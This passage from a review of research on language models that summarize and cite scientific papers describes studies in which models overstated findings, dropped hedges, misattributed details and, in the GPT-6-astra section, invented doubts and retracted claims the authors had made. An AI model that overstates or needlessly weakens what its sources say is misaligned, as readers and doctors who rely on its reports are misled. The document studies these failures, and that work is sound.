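|---|---|---|---|---|
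| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

Partial support is again the most common result for two of the three models. Some of it may be an artifact, because a claim can rest on a detail in a paper's body but not its abstract. The GLM-5.1 row is also less certain, because it has few citations and GLM-5.1 was itself the judge. However, a second judge, Opus-4.7, also ranked GLM-5.1 last.

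Cited claims seem to be less accurate in long reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested deep research agents. Even for the strongest models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of the cited claims were accurate according to their sources. When two leading models went from 2 to 150 tool calls, such as searches and page visits, their accuracy fell by about 42% on average. A judge in this kind of test can look anywhere on the cited page, so accuracy would presumably be lower if a short quotation had to support each claim.

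Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, did ask for quotations. They gave three tools 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe, and asked for a record of how each article used the term, with a supporting quotation. Codex, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than any in the clinical test, gave 100 quotations, all word for word. Claude Code, which ran on Opus 5, gave 101, also all word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101.

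The judgments in the same rows were much less reliable. According to a published review, 84 of the articles mention the plume only in passing. Codex classified 79% of those as discussing it substantially, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. This failure differs somewhat from an unsupported detail in a sentence, because one quotation can show that an article uses a term but hardly how much of the article is about it. NotebookLM also recorded that 33 articles described a prefrontal trough, a band of low pressure ahead of a cold front, when the review had recorded no such description in them. Claude Code made this mistake for 10 articles, and Codex for none.

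## Do language models broaden the findings of the papers they summarize?

In the clinical test, models overstated their quotations in 6% of cases, but they were writing from guidelines, which are largely general advice. A research paper reports what happened to the people in one study, so a model has more ways to broaden it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models broaden papers' findings when summarizing them. The models didn't have to quote anything, so the results concern the wording of claims, not the choice of evidence.

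### Ten models and 300 texts

Peters and Chin-Yee chose four models in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. These models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are much older than the leading models in the clinical test.

The texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from four medical journals (*The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and half from four broader journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, working back from December 2023. The full articles were clinical studies from the same medical journals that an expert had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors.

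Of the 4,900 summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts and 600 covered full articles. Some models summarized the same texts several times, as a retest or with a different prompt. One prompt only asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The six newer models received only the medical abstracts, not the other hundred, and only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized full articles.

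Two experts then labeled each text "generalized" if its conclusions had any of the three features described earlier (a generic, the present tense or a recommendation), and "restricted" if they had none. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, independently labeled 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Peters and Chin-Yee describe only the third researcher as blinded, so the two main coders may have known which texts a model had written. This could have affected some borderline labels, but the high agreement makes a large effect unlikely.

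### Results for each model

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized. Here is how many of each model's summaries of them were:

| Model | Generalized summaries, simple prompt | Difference from the 20 originals | Difference across all prompts tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | +69 | +56 to +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | +45 | +45 to +60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | +31 | one prompt only |
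| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | +30 | +30 to +36 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | +26 | +26 to +67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | +21 | one prompt only |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | +20 | one prompt only |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | +14 | +14 to +26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | +11 | +4 to +19 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | one prompt only |

Because there were 100 abstracts, each difference is also a percentage. The paper's text gives a range of 69–73% for LLaMA 3.3, which leaves out the model's 56% score with the step-by-step prompt.

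Peters and Chin-Yee call these differences "overall" overgeneralizations. Each is one total minus another, so it can be negative. Of the abstracts Claude 2 summarized, 20 were generalized, compared with 19 of its summaries, which gives −1%. A summary that broadens its original cancels out one that narrows it, so Claude 2 may still have broadened some findings.

The "specific" count avoids this by comparing each summary with its own original. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o turned 48 restricted abstracts into generalized summaries and 3 generalized abstracts into restricted ones. The overall count is the difference, 45. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13.

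Both counts understate how often the worst models broadened a finding when they could, because only summaries of the 80 restricted medical abstracts could count as broader. With the prompt that warned against inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the findings of 73 of those 80 abstracts, or 91%.

Even fewer of the abstracts from the broader journals could be generalized further, because most already were. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 were generalized, including 20 of the 100 medical ones, so the other 88 were among the 100 non-medical ones. With the simple prompt, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries of the non-medical abstracts, about the same number. The evidence that models broaden findings therefore comes almost entirely from medicine, where the abstracts are unusually restrained.

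### Claude models and newer models

In a regression analysis, summaries from six of the ten models contained significantly more generalized conclusions than the original abstracts. The other four models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that the Claude models didn't share the tendency, and they recommend Claude for summarizing science.

However, ChatGPT-4.5 fell just below the 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet just above it (p = 0.064), although they wrote nearly the same number of generalized summaries (41 and 40). Neither model meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the methods section sets for this analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed only 2, a split that would very rarely occur by chance if the model had no tendency either way. It seems more accurate to say that Claude models broadened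 findings less often than most of the other models.

The paper also reports that newer models tended to do worse. The table shows this most clearly within model families. LLaMA went from 51 generalized summaries to 89, and Claude from 19 to 31 to 40. The GPT models rose from 34 to 50 to 65 but fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5.

There is little evidence about whether the trend continued. In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch reports using the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the paper by Peters and Chin-Yee. The same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear, but Grawitch calls this single-article test anecdotal. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues warn that models may keep producing overly broad summaries because they interpret generics more widely than authors intend. The rates in the table describe those ten models and could be too high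 or too low for current ones.

### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

The paper's best-known result is that the models' summaries of full articles were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalizations. The figure is an odds ratio (4.85), not a ratio of frequencies.

Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. Of the medical abstracts, 20 were generalized and 80 were not, so the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. For ChatGPT-4o's summaries with the simple prompt, the odds were 65/35, or 1.86. The odds ratio is 1.86 divided by 0.25, or about 7.4, but the summaries were generalized only 3.25 times as often as the abstracts (65 versus 20). The odds grow faster than the frequency because, as more summaries are generalized, fewer remain in the other group.

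The published odds ratio for ChatGPT-4o is 9, because the regression also adjusts for factors such as the prompt and differences between abstracts. For LLaMA 3.3 it is 39, and the paper describes its summaries as 39 times more likely to be generalized. But the actual frequencies were 89% and 20%, so generalization was about 4.5 times as frequent.

What 4.85 means in practice depends on how often the human summaries were generalized:

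| Human summaries generalized | Model summaries generalized, if the odds ratio is 4.85 | Ratio of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 |

The third row is probably the closest. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (2024), Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee reviewed 533 articles published in the same four medical journals between January 2022 and May 2023. They found at least one generalized claim in 53.5% of the articles, and no evidence that *Journal Watch* summaries differed from articles in this respect. If roughly half of the human summaries in the later study were also generalized, the models' summaries were less than twice as likely to be generalized, which is still a large difference.

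The ratio of 4.85 also combines quite different results from different models. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, one through its programming interface and three through ChatGPT-4. Compared with the human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for the programming interface set, between 3 and 6.5 for the ChatGPT-4 sets, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison didn't include any Claude models.

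### The paper and its press release

Language models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. The press release announced a study co-written by someone who works at the university.

The 73% comes from one condition, in which LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the 100 medical abstracts after being told not to introduce inaccuracies. With the same instruction and abstracts, the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4%. "Up to" makes the sentence technically correct, but a reader who uses ChatGPT or Claude would learn little from it. The release also names *Nature* and *Science* among the journals, although none of their abstracts contributed to the 73%.

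The release makes a bigger change by calling the conclusions "inaccurate." Peters and Chin-Yee counted conclusions that were worded more broadly than the original's, whether or not they were true, and some of the 73 may well be true. The release therefore overstates its source.

The release also describes chatbots as nearly five times as likely as people to produce broad generalizations, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of frequencies. The university copied that wording from the paper's own abstract. The release does mention that Claude models did best.

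The headline is in the present tense, so the two coders would presumably have labeled the release as generalized. But the paper's abstract also concludes in the present tense that the results "indicate a strong bias in many widely used LLMs". The original would therefore count as generalized too, and the specific count would record no overgeneralization, despite the change from "broader" to "inaccurate".

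### How often people misreport research

The *Journal Watch* writers' summaries were not significantly more likely to be generalized than the articles themselves. Other human writing about research is less faithful.

Medical authors often cite sources that don't support what they write. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 citations in total. Researchers in this field call any cited claim a "quotation", even when it copies no words. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of these claims were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. One major error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error was "42 patients" where the source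 had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s.

Older estimates were higher, partly because of how researchers counted. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%. Many of the underlying studies reported only the number of references checked, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this, the same 28 studies gave 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* reports 14.5% for original research articles after a similar correction.

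These checkers could look anywhere in the source, so their figures aren't comparable to claude-opus-5's 37.1% for full support from a short quotation. The share of claims that still lacked support after the search of the guidelines is a closer match. It ranged from about 7% for gpt-5.4 to 15% for claude-opus-5, which is no worse than the human rate. But the models had an easier task because they already had the relevant text.

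Press releases are a better comparison for broadened findings. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they announced (*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014). The researchers checked whether the releases gave more direct advice than the papers, made stronger causal claims about correlational studies, or presented animal results as if they applied to people. They compared causal claims on a scale with steps such as "is associated with", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases".

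Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated this with releases from 2014 and 2015. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, studied releases from journals instead, and *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* gives their rates. The percentages cover only the releases for which each kind of exaggeration could arise, so the causal column, for instance, leaves out randomized trials:

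| Press releases | More direct advice | Stronger causal claims | Animal results applied to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| British universities, 2011 | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| British universities, 2014–2015 | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Journals | 23% | 21% | not given |

The fall in the last column may simply be because most of the universities had by then signed an agreement to be open about their animal research. Some press officers had previously avoided mentioning animals so as not to identify the laboratories. Causal overstatement may also have declined after the first study attracted attention. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports a rate of 28% in 2014 and 13% in 2015, but the samples were small, so this could be a natural fluctuation.

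When a 2011 press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Here too, the ratio of the percentages (4.5) differs from the odds ratio (about 20). The data are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

Press offices and models seem to differ in how often they make each kind of error. In the first study by Sumner and colleagues, 85 of 462 press releases (18%) gave more direct advice than their papers. The older models in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee turned a description into a recommendation in usually about 3%, and at most 5%, of their summaries. They introduced a generic claim or changed the tense much more often. The comparison is rough because press releases are longer than these summaries and Sumner and colleagues also counted implicit advice.

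### Experts writing for experts

The *Journal Watch* writers are specialists who write for doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that these writers may not represent human summarizers in general. They suggest that university media offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate, and the press release studies support this. So the comparison shows that three models wrote more broadly than careful specialists, but not that they wrote more broadly than the average journalist or press officer.

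The models also had no instructions about their role or audience. They were prompted for a summary with a title, because *Journal Watch* summaries have titles. Peters and Chin-Yee leave for future research whether telling a model to write as a specialist for other specialists would make it more careful.

Specialists are still a sensible standard for deciding whether to trust an AI-written medical summary. A doctor choosing between a chatbot and the specialists' summaries in *Journal Watch* needs to know how those two compare, even if press officers exaggerate too.

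### Is a broader sentence necessarily worse?

Whether a text counts as generalized depends on its grammar. One paper reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralization because the tense changed, but many readers would think it reports the finding fairly.

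Tense affects the results even more than the three categories suggest. In every condition with the older models, the number of summaries with a specific overgeneralization exactly equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. For example, both numbers are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt. The numbers probably match because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations rarely appeared without another present-tense claim. So the count of specific overgeneralizations was in practice a count of summaries that introduced the present tense. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the newer models.

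The counts are still informative, because a change of tense often accompanies a larger change. One original reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, those given aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those given enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" after such operations, leaving out the osteoarthritis and the 90 days. But this sentence counts the same as the one about coffee, so the counts can't show how many of the changes matter.

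Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generics and present-tense claims can be warranted and useful, but they reply that a user who asks only for a summary should get one that keeps the scope of the original. Grawitch disagrees, arguing that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation and that their study measures fidelity to a text more than distortion of the evidence.

Grawitch seems right about what the study measures, but the reply by Peters and Chin-Yee is stronger for cited reports because a citation attributes a claim to its source. If a model generalizes from a trial, the reader needs to know that the inference came from the model rather than the trial's authors. A report can generalize openly by giving the result first and then its wider meaning.

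Researchers who code human writing for exaggeration have had similar trouble with grammar. In an example from Bratton and colleagues, a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, and a press officer adds that people should still not eat too much of it. Coders would count this as exaggerated advice, although it makes the message more cautious. Bratton and colleagues conclude that no single rule can identify exaggerated advice. They also report that readers don't consistently distinguish between some steps on the causal scale, such as "linked to" and "might increase". Merging those steps lowered the exaggeration rates, but news still tended to be exaggerated when the press release was.

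Some labels are debatable even by the researchers' own criteria. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered", which Peters and Chin-Yee present as a change from description to recommendation. But in the earlier review, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee had counted statements that results "support the use of" a treatment as recommendations, so by that rule the abstract already contained one.

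### The original text as a standard

A paper's own claims can also be stronger or weaker than its evidence supports. If a model repeats an overstated claim, comparing the summary with the paper won't reveal the problem. A reasonable summary may also be counted as an error if the paper is too cautious.

Authors often seem to overclaim. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalize beyond their samples automatically and often without noticing. In the review of 533 medical articles, 280 made claims that went beyond the country or region studied. Only about a tenth of these gave any reason to expect the result to hold elsewhere, and articles with broader claims did not have larger or more varied samples. This suggests that authors don't choose the scope of their claims mainly by looking at their evidence. The broader claims may still be true,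 since many treatments work the same way in different countries.

A journal's house style seems to matter at least as much. Generalized claims appeared in 83.7% of the articles in *The Lancet* but only 19.1% of those in *JAMA*, whose publisher instructs authors to limit conclusions to the population their sample represents. A model could therefore write the same present-tense sentence about two similar trials, one from each journal, and match the claim in one article while broadening the claim in the other. The evidence itself would be a better standard than the article's wording, and *RIGOURATE* (2026) proposes measuring scientific exaggeration by comparing claims with it.

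Grawitch also objects that abstracts are short and cautious by design, while discussion sections routinely go further. A summary that is too broad compared with the abstract might therefore be restrained compared with the discussion. This is a fair point about the 4,300 abstract summaries, but Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 600 article summaries with the full articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times as high in those summaries as in the articles, so the choice of abstracts can't explain the whole effect.

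Abstracts may not be the most cautious part of a paper either. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in each section. In six of the journals, the result was stated most weakly in the discussion and most strongly in the abstract or the conclusions section. The other two, in the humanities and social sciences, showed little difference between sections. These ratings come from one model and cover one publisher's journals, and they measure how strong a claim is, not how broad. Grawitch could still be right that discussions contain the broadest claims, because a discussion can state the main result carefully and also make a sweeping remark about what it might mean.

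## Do language models turn tentative findings into firm ones?

Peters and Chin-Yee had no category for a dropped hedge. A model could change "may reduce" to "reduces" without affecting their count, because both are in the present tense.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models reword sentences from research papers and radiology reports, then checked whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. They call a change in either direction certainty distortion.

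### Measuring a change in certainty

Let $c(x)$ be how certain a text $x$ sounds, from 0 to 1. For an original text $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$, the difference is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

A positive difference means the model's version sounds more certain. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the difference isn't zero. It has an upward part (the share with $\delta > 0$) and a downward part (the share with $\delta < 0$). If a model makes 30 of 100 sentences more certain and 15 less certain, its certainty distortion is 45%. Errors in both directions add to this total, but they cancel out in the "overall" count by Peters and Chin-Yee.

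Belem and colleagues tried to measure the difference in certainty between two texts by scoring each one alone and subtracting. They used small classifiers trained on human ratings, but the scores clustered near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 after the verb became "strongly support". A language model that scored texts one at a time also missed many small changes.

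They therefore give an LLM judge, gpt-5.4-mini, both texts at once, without revealing which is the original. The judge rates which text presents its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B" with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers favor different texts, they count the pair as unchanged.

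In an early trial, the judge detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so some of the shifts below are probably noise. Human raters agree only weakly on such comparisons, but the judge matched their average better than a typical rater did.

### Rewriting single sentences

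The scientific sentences are 397 findings from SPICED, a dataset that pairs findings in papers with news sentences about them. Models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical sentences are 800 observations from chest X-ray reports, which the models paraphrased or simplified for patients. Half of the medical sentences were chosen because they sounded uncertain, so the medical sample contains more hedges than ordinary reports.

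Here is how often each model changed the certainty, in percent. The last two columns divide upward shifts by downward ones:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Up/down, science | Up/down, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
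| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Rewriting text as news changed its certainty most. One original reads "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence that", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered".

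Most of these shifts are slight changes in tone. In one paraphrase, "We show" became "Our analysis proves", which is stronger but would mislead few readers about the result. If only the judge's "clearly" answers count, the rates for news rewriting fall from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Even by this count, four of the five models strengthened findings more often than they weakened them.

The gap between science and radiology is hard to interpret. Belem and colleagues suggest that training data may include similar scientific claims but nothing about an individual patient, but the prompts also differ. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the text, which pushes models to replace hedges along with other wording. The radiology prompt had no such instruction, and the one for simplifying required models to preserve all clinical information.

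### Which way the shifts go

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano was roughly balanced on science but had the most lopsided ratio in radiology. Llama 3.3 was balanced on science and lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology.

The exception for Llama may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with one of the trained classifiers, Llama's radiology paraphrases were more certain than the originals in 11.8% of cases and less certain in 1.2%. The classifier is weaker than the judge, but both showed GPT-5.4-nano raising and lowering certainty about equally often on science.

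The shift toward certainty on science also comes mostly from the news task. Averaged over the five models, 39.7% of news rewrites were more certain than the original and 24.6% were less certain, compared with 26.7% and 23.9% of paraphrases. A model that rewords a finding without trying to make it newsworthy therefore seems to overstate and understate it almost equally often, at least with sentences like these. One rewrite weakened a finding by changing "is therefore shown to be" to "The results suggest".

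The tilt toward certainty could be an artifact of the sentences in the dataset. A heavily hedged sentence has little room to become less certain, and the reverse is true of one that already sounds certain. If most of the sentences are hedged, even random changes would mostly make them sound more certain.

To test this, Belem and colleagues compared the most certain quarter of the original sentences with the most hedged quarter. The two groups are the same size, so the limits on how far certainty can rise or fall should roughly balance out. But on science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50–75% of the hedged sentences more certain, while models made only 20–50% of the certain ones less certain. In radiology, the figures were 25–30% and under 16%. Llama was again an exception, since it weakened certain sentences at least as often as it strengthened hedged ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini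 also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that were already in the most certain quarter.

This is good evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. It doesn't rule out that models make every sentence more like the typical one, which in radiology is an unhedged statement such as "Lung volumes are mildly decreased." That would change hedged sentences more than confident ones.

### Repeated rewriting

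An AI system that writes a long report may reword the same finding several times, first in its notes, then in a summary of the notes and then in a draft. Belem and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this process by having a model paraphrase a sentence, then reword its own output, for five rounds. They compared each paraphrase with the original sentence.

For scientific findings, most shifts in certainty occurred in the first round, and the rates then stayed about level. In radiology, upward shifts kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. Downward shifts hardly increased for any model.

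One chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs. The wording became "may be present" in a later version and "are present" in one after that. Each change looks small, so a check that compared each version only with the previous one might pass them all.

The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones (4.84 versus 1.54 per 100 words), so a model has more to remove over several rewrites, though Belem and colleagues don't treat this difference as an established cause. For a report based on research papers, the first rewrite probably matters most.

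### Larger models

The five models are mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also ran larger versions on the news task and on radiology paraphrases. They give the total and the upward share, and the downward share here is the difference:

| Model | News, up | News, down | Radiology, up | Radiology, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
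| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Size helped the Claude models on news, where upward shifts fell from 49.6% to 31.7%. It made no difference to upward shifts for Gemini.

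Most of the models in this study inflated certainty, but not all did. The total rate of certainty changes can mislead because it counts changes in both directions. GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46.1% of its news rewrites, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano, but it weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, which might have affected this result. However, the trained classifier also found that GPT-5.4-mini weakened more findings than it strengthened.

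### Whole abstracts and reports

Report writers usually work from texts longer than one sentence, so Belem and colleagues had the original five models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts or summarize each in one sentence. The models also paraphrased or simplified the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. For these longer texts, the judge first matched each claim or sentence with its counterpart and then compared their certainty.

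Models changed certainty much less often than in single-sentence paraphrases, altering 15.0–24.8% of matched claims from the abstracts and 2.0–5.0% of matched sentences from the X-ray reports. But the shifts in the abstracts were more one-sided, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases in certainty for every decrease. The average upward rate fell from 26.7% in single-sentence paraphrases to about 17%, while the downward rate fell from 23.9% to about 3%. Most of the improvement was therefore in understated claims, which are less worrying than overstated ones.

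This comparison is rough because the tasks and the judge's instructions differ. The researchers also haven't checked this version of the judge against human raters, and they describe the results as initial evidence.

### Comparisons with human writing

SPICED includes the sentences that journalists wrote about each finding. The same judge marked a change of certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the five models' news rewrites.

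Belem and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists weren't rewording a single sentence on request, may have had more context, and had their own editorial goals.

The choice of sentences probably also favors the journalists. The researchers kept only pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 in the dataset for how closely the news sentence matches the finding. This would tend to exclude news sentences that differed greatly from the paper, but the models' sentences were not filtered this way. The human rate could therefore be well above 23.9% in science news generally. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

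Other researchers have counted hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as common. This is consistent with models removing caution, but the field also changed in other ways over the same period. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, found twice as much "performed hesitancy" (language that sounds uncertain without identifying any real uncertainty) in essays by language models as in human essays. Neither count compares claims with their sources, so neither shows whether a model kept a finding's original certainty.

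### Newer GPT models can be too cautious

The latest GPT models can make the opposite mistake. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The prompt was to revise each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". An LLM judge then tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims:

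| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |

A retraction means that the new text explicitly denies the claim as the authors made it, for example by stating that the results do not establish it.

The number of unsupported qualifications GPT-6-astra added depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the model added no more than the authors' own paragraphs contained. When the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph and didn't mention reviewers, the model added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. Telling a model to check every claim might therefore produce weaker claims than asking only for clear prose.

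Some of this caution is justified. Two PhD students compared a set of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers, and both classed 18 of them as retractions. They agreed that 13 of the 18 were warranted and that one was unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both judged 36 redundant.

A cited report can safely soften a claim, but not invent a doubt about it. In one case, a paper's readability scores confirmed that one type of summary simplified the research more. GPT-6-astra, which had only a paragraph from the paper, wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". A report that put that sentence beside a quotation of the paper's claim would be adding a doubt that the paper didn't express.

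### A hedged quotation beside a firm claim

One finding in SPICED is that the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" important in decisions about antibiotics. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its paraphrase that these decisions are "heavily influenced" by both. If a report made that claim and quoted the original alongside it, the quotation would pass the verbatim check. A careful reader could compare the two and notice that "appears to be" was missing, but a hurried reader might take the quotation as confirmation.

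After several drafts, a claim may be much firmer than its source, even though a quotation copied from that source still includes the word "may".

Belem and colleagues didn't ask their models to quote anything, so their rates may not apply to reports that quote their sources. A model that has to copy out the hedge might be less likely to overstate the claim beside it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, assembled pairs of accurate quotations and overstated claims. In one pair, the source says that men "may have been more susceptible" to a plague, and the claim is that they were. But they selected their pairs to test citation checkers, so the pairs don't show how common the problem is.

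The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often language models turn tentative findings into firm ones. Its "strength inflation" label covers both dropped hedges and firmer recommendations. The main judge applied the label to 293 of the 7,049 claims with genuine quotations, or 4.2%. The rate ranged from 1.7% for gpt-5.4-mini to 7.7% for claude-haiku-4.5. The two alternative judges applied it less often, to 2.8% and 3.1% of all the claims.

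These rates understate the risk for a hedged quotation, because many of the quotations contain no hedge. If only a third of them contained a hedge or a recommendation that a claim could strengthen, the main judge's rate among those would be about 12%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many quotations were hedged, or how many of the 293 claims dropped a hedge, so the true rate is unknown.

Their judge also applies a coarser test than the one Belem and colleagues used, and would probably not flag a change from "show" to "demonstrate". The 4.2% is therefore more comparable to the 4.3–15.6% of news rewrites with a clear shift than to the 44–75% with any shift.

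## What happens when one conclusion rests on many sources?

Suppose a report claims that a drug lowers blood pressure and accurately quotes three trials that found this. The report also cites two trials in which the drug had no effect on blood pressure, but only for a minor point about side effects. A checker that compares each claim with its own quotation would find no problem, even though the conclusion is too strong for the five trials together.

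Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of that evidence supports at least part of it.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

The second condition separates smoothing from plain invention. The third is the hard one to check, because someone has to read all the sources and weigh them against each other. Singha Roy and colleagues propose a method, SmoothScore, that uses language models to do this.

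### How SmoothScore works

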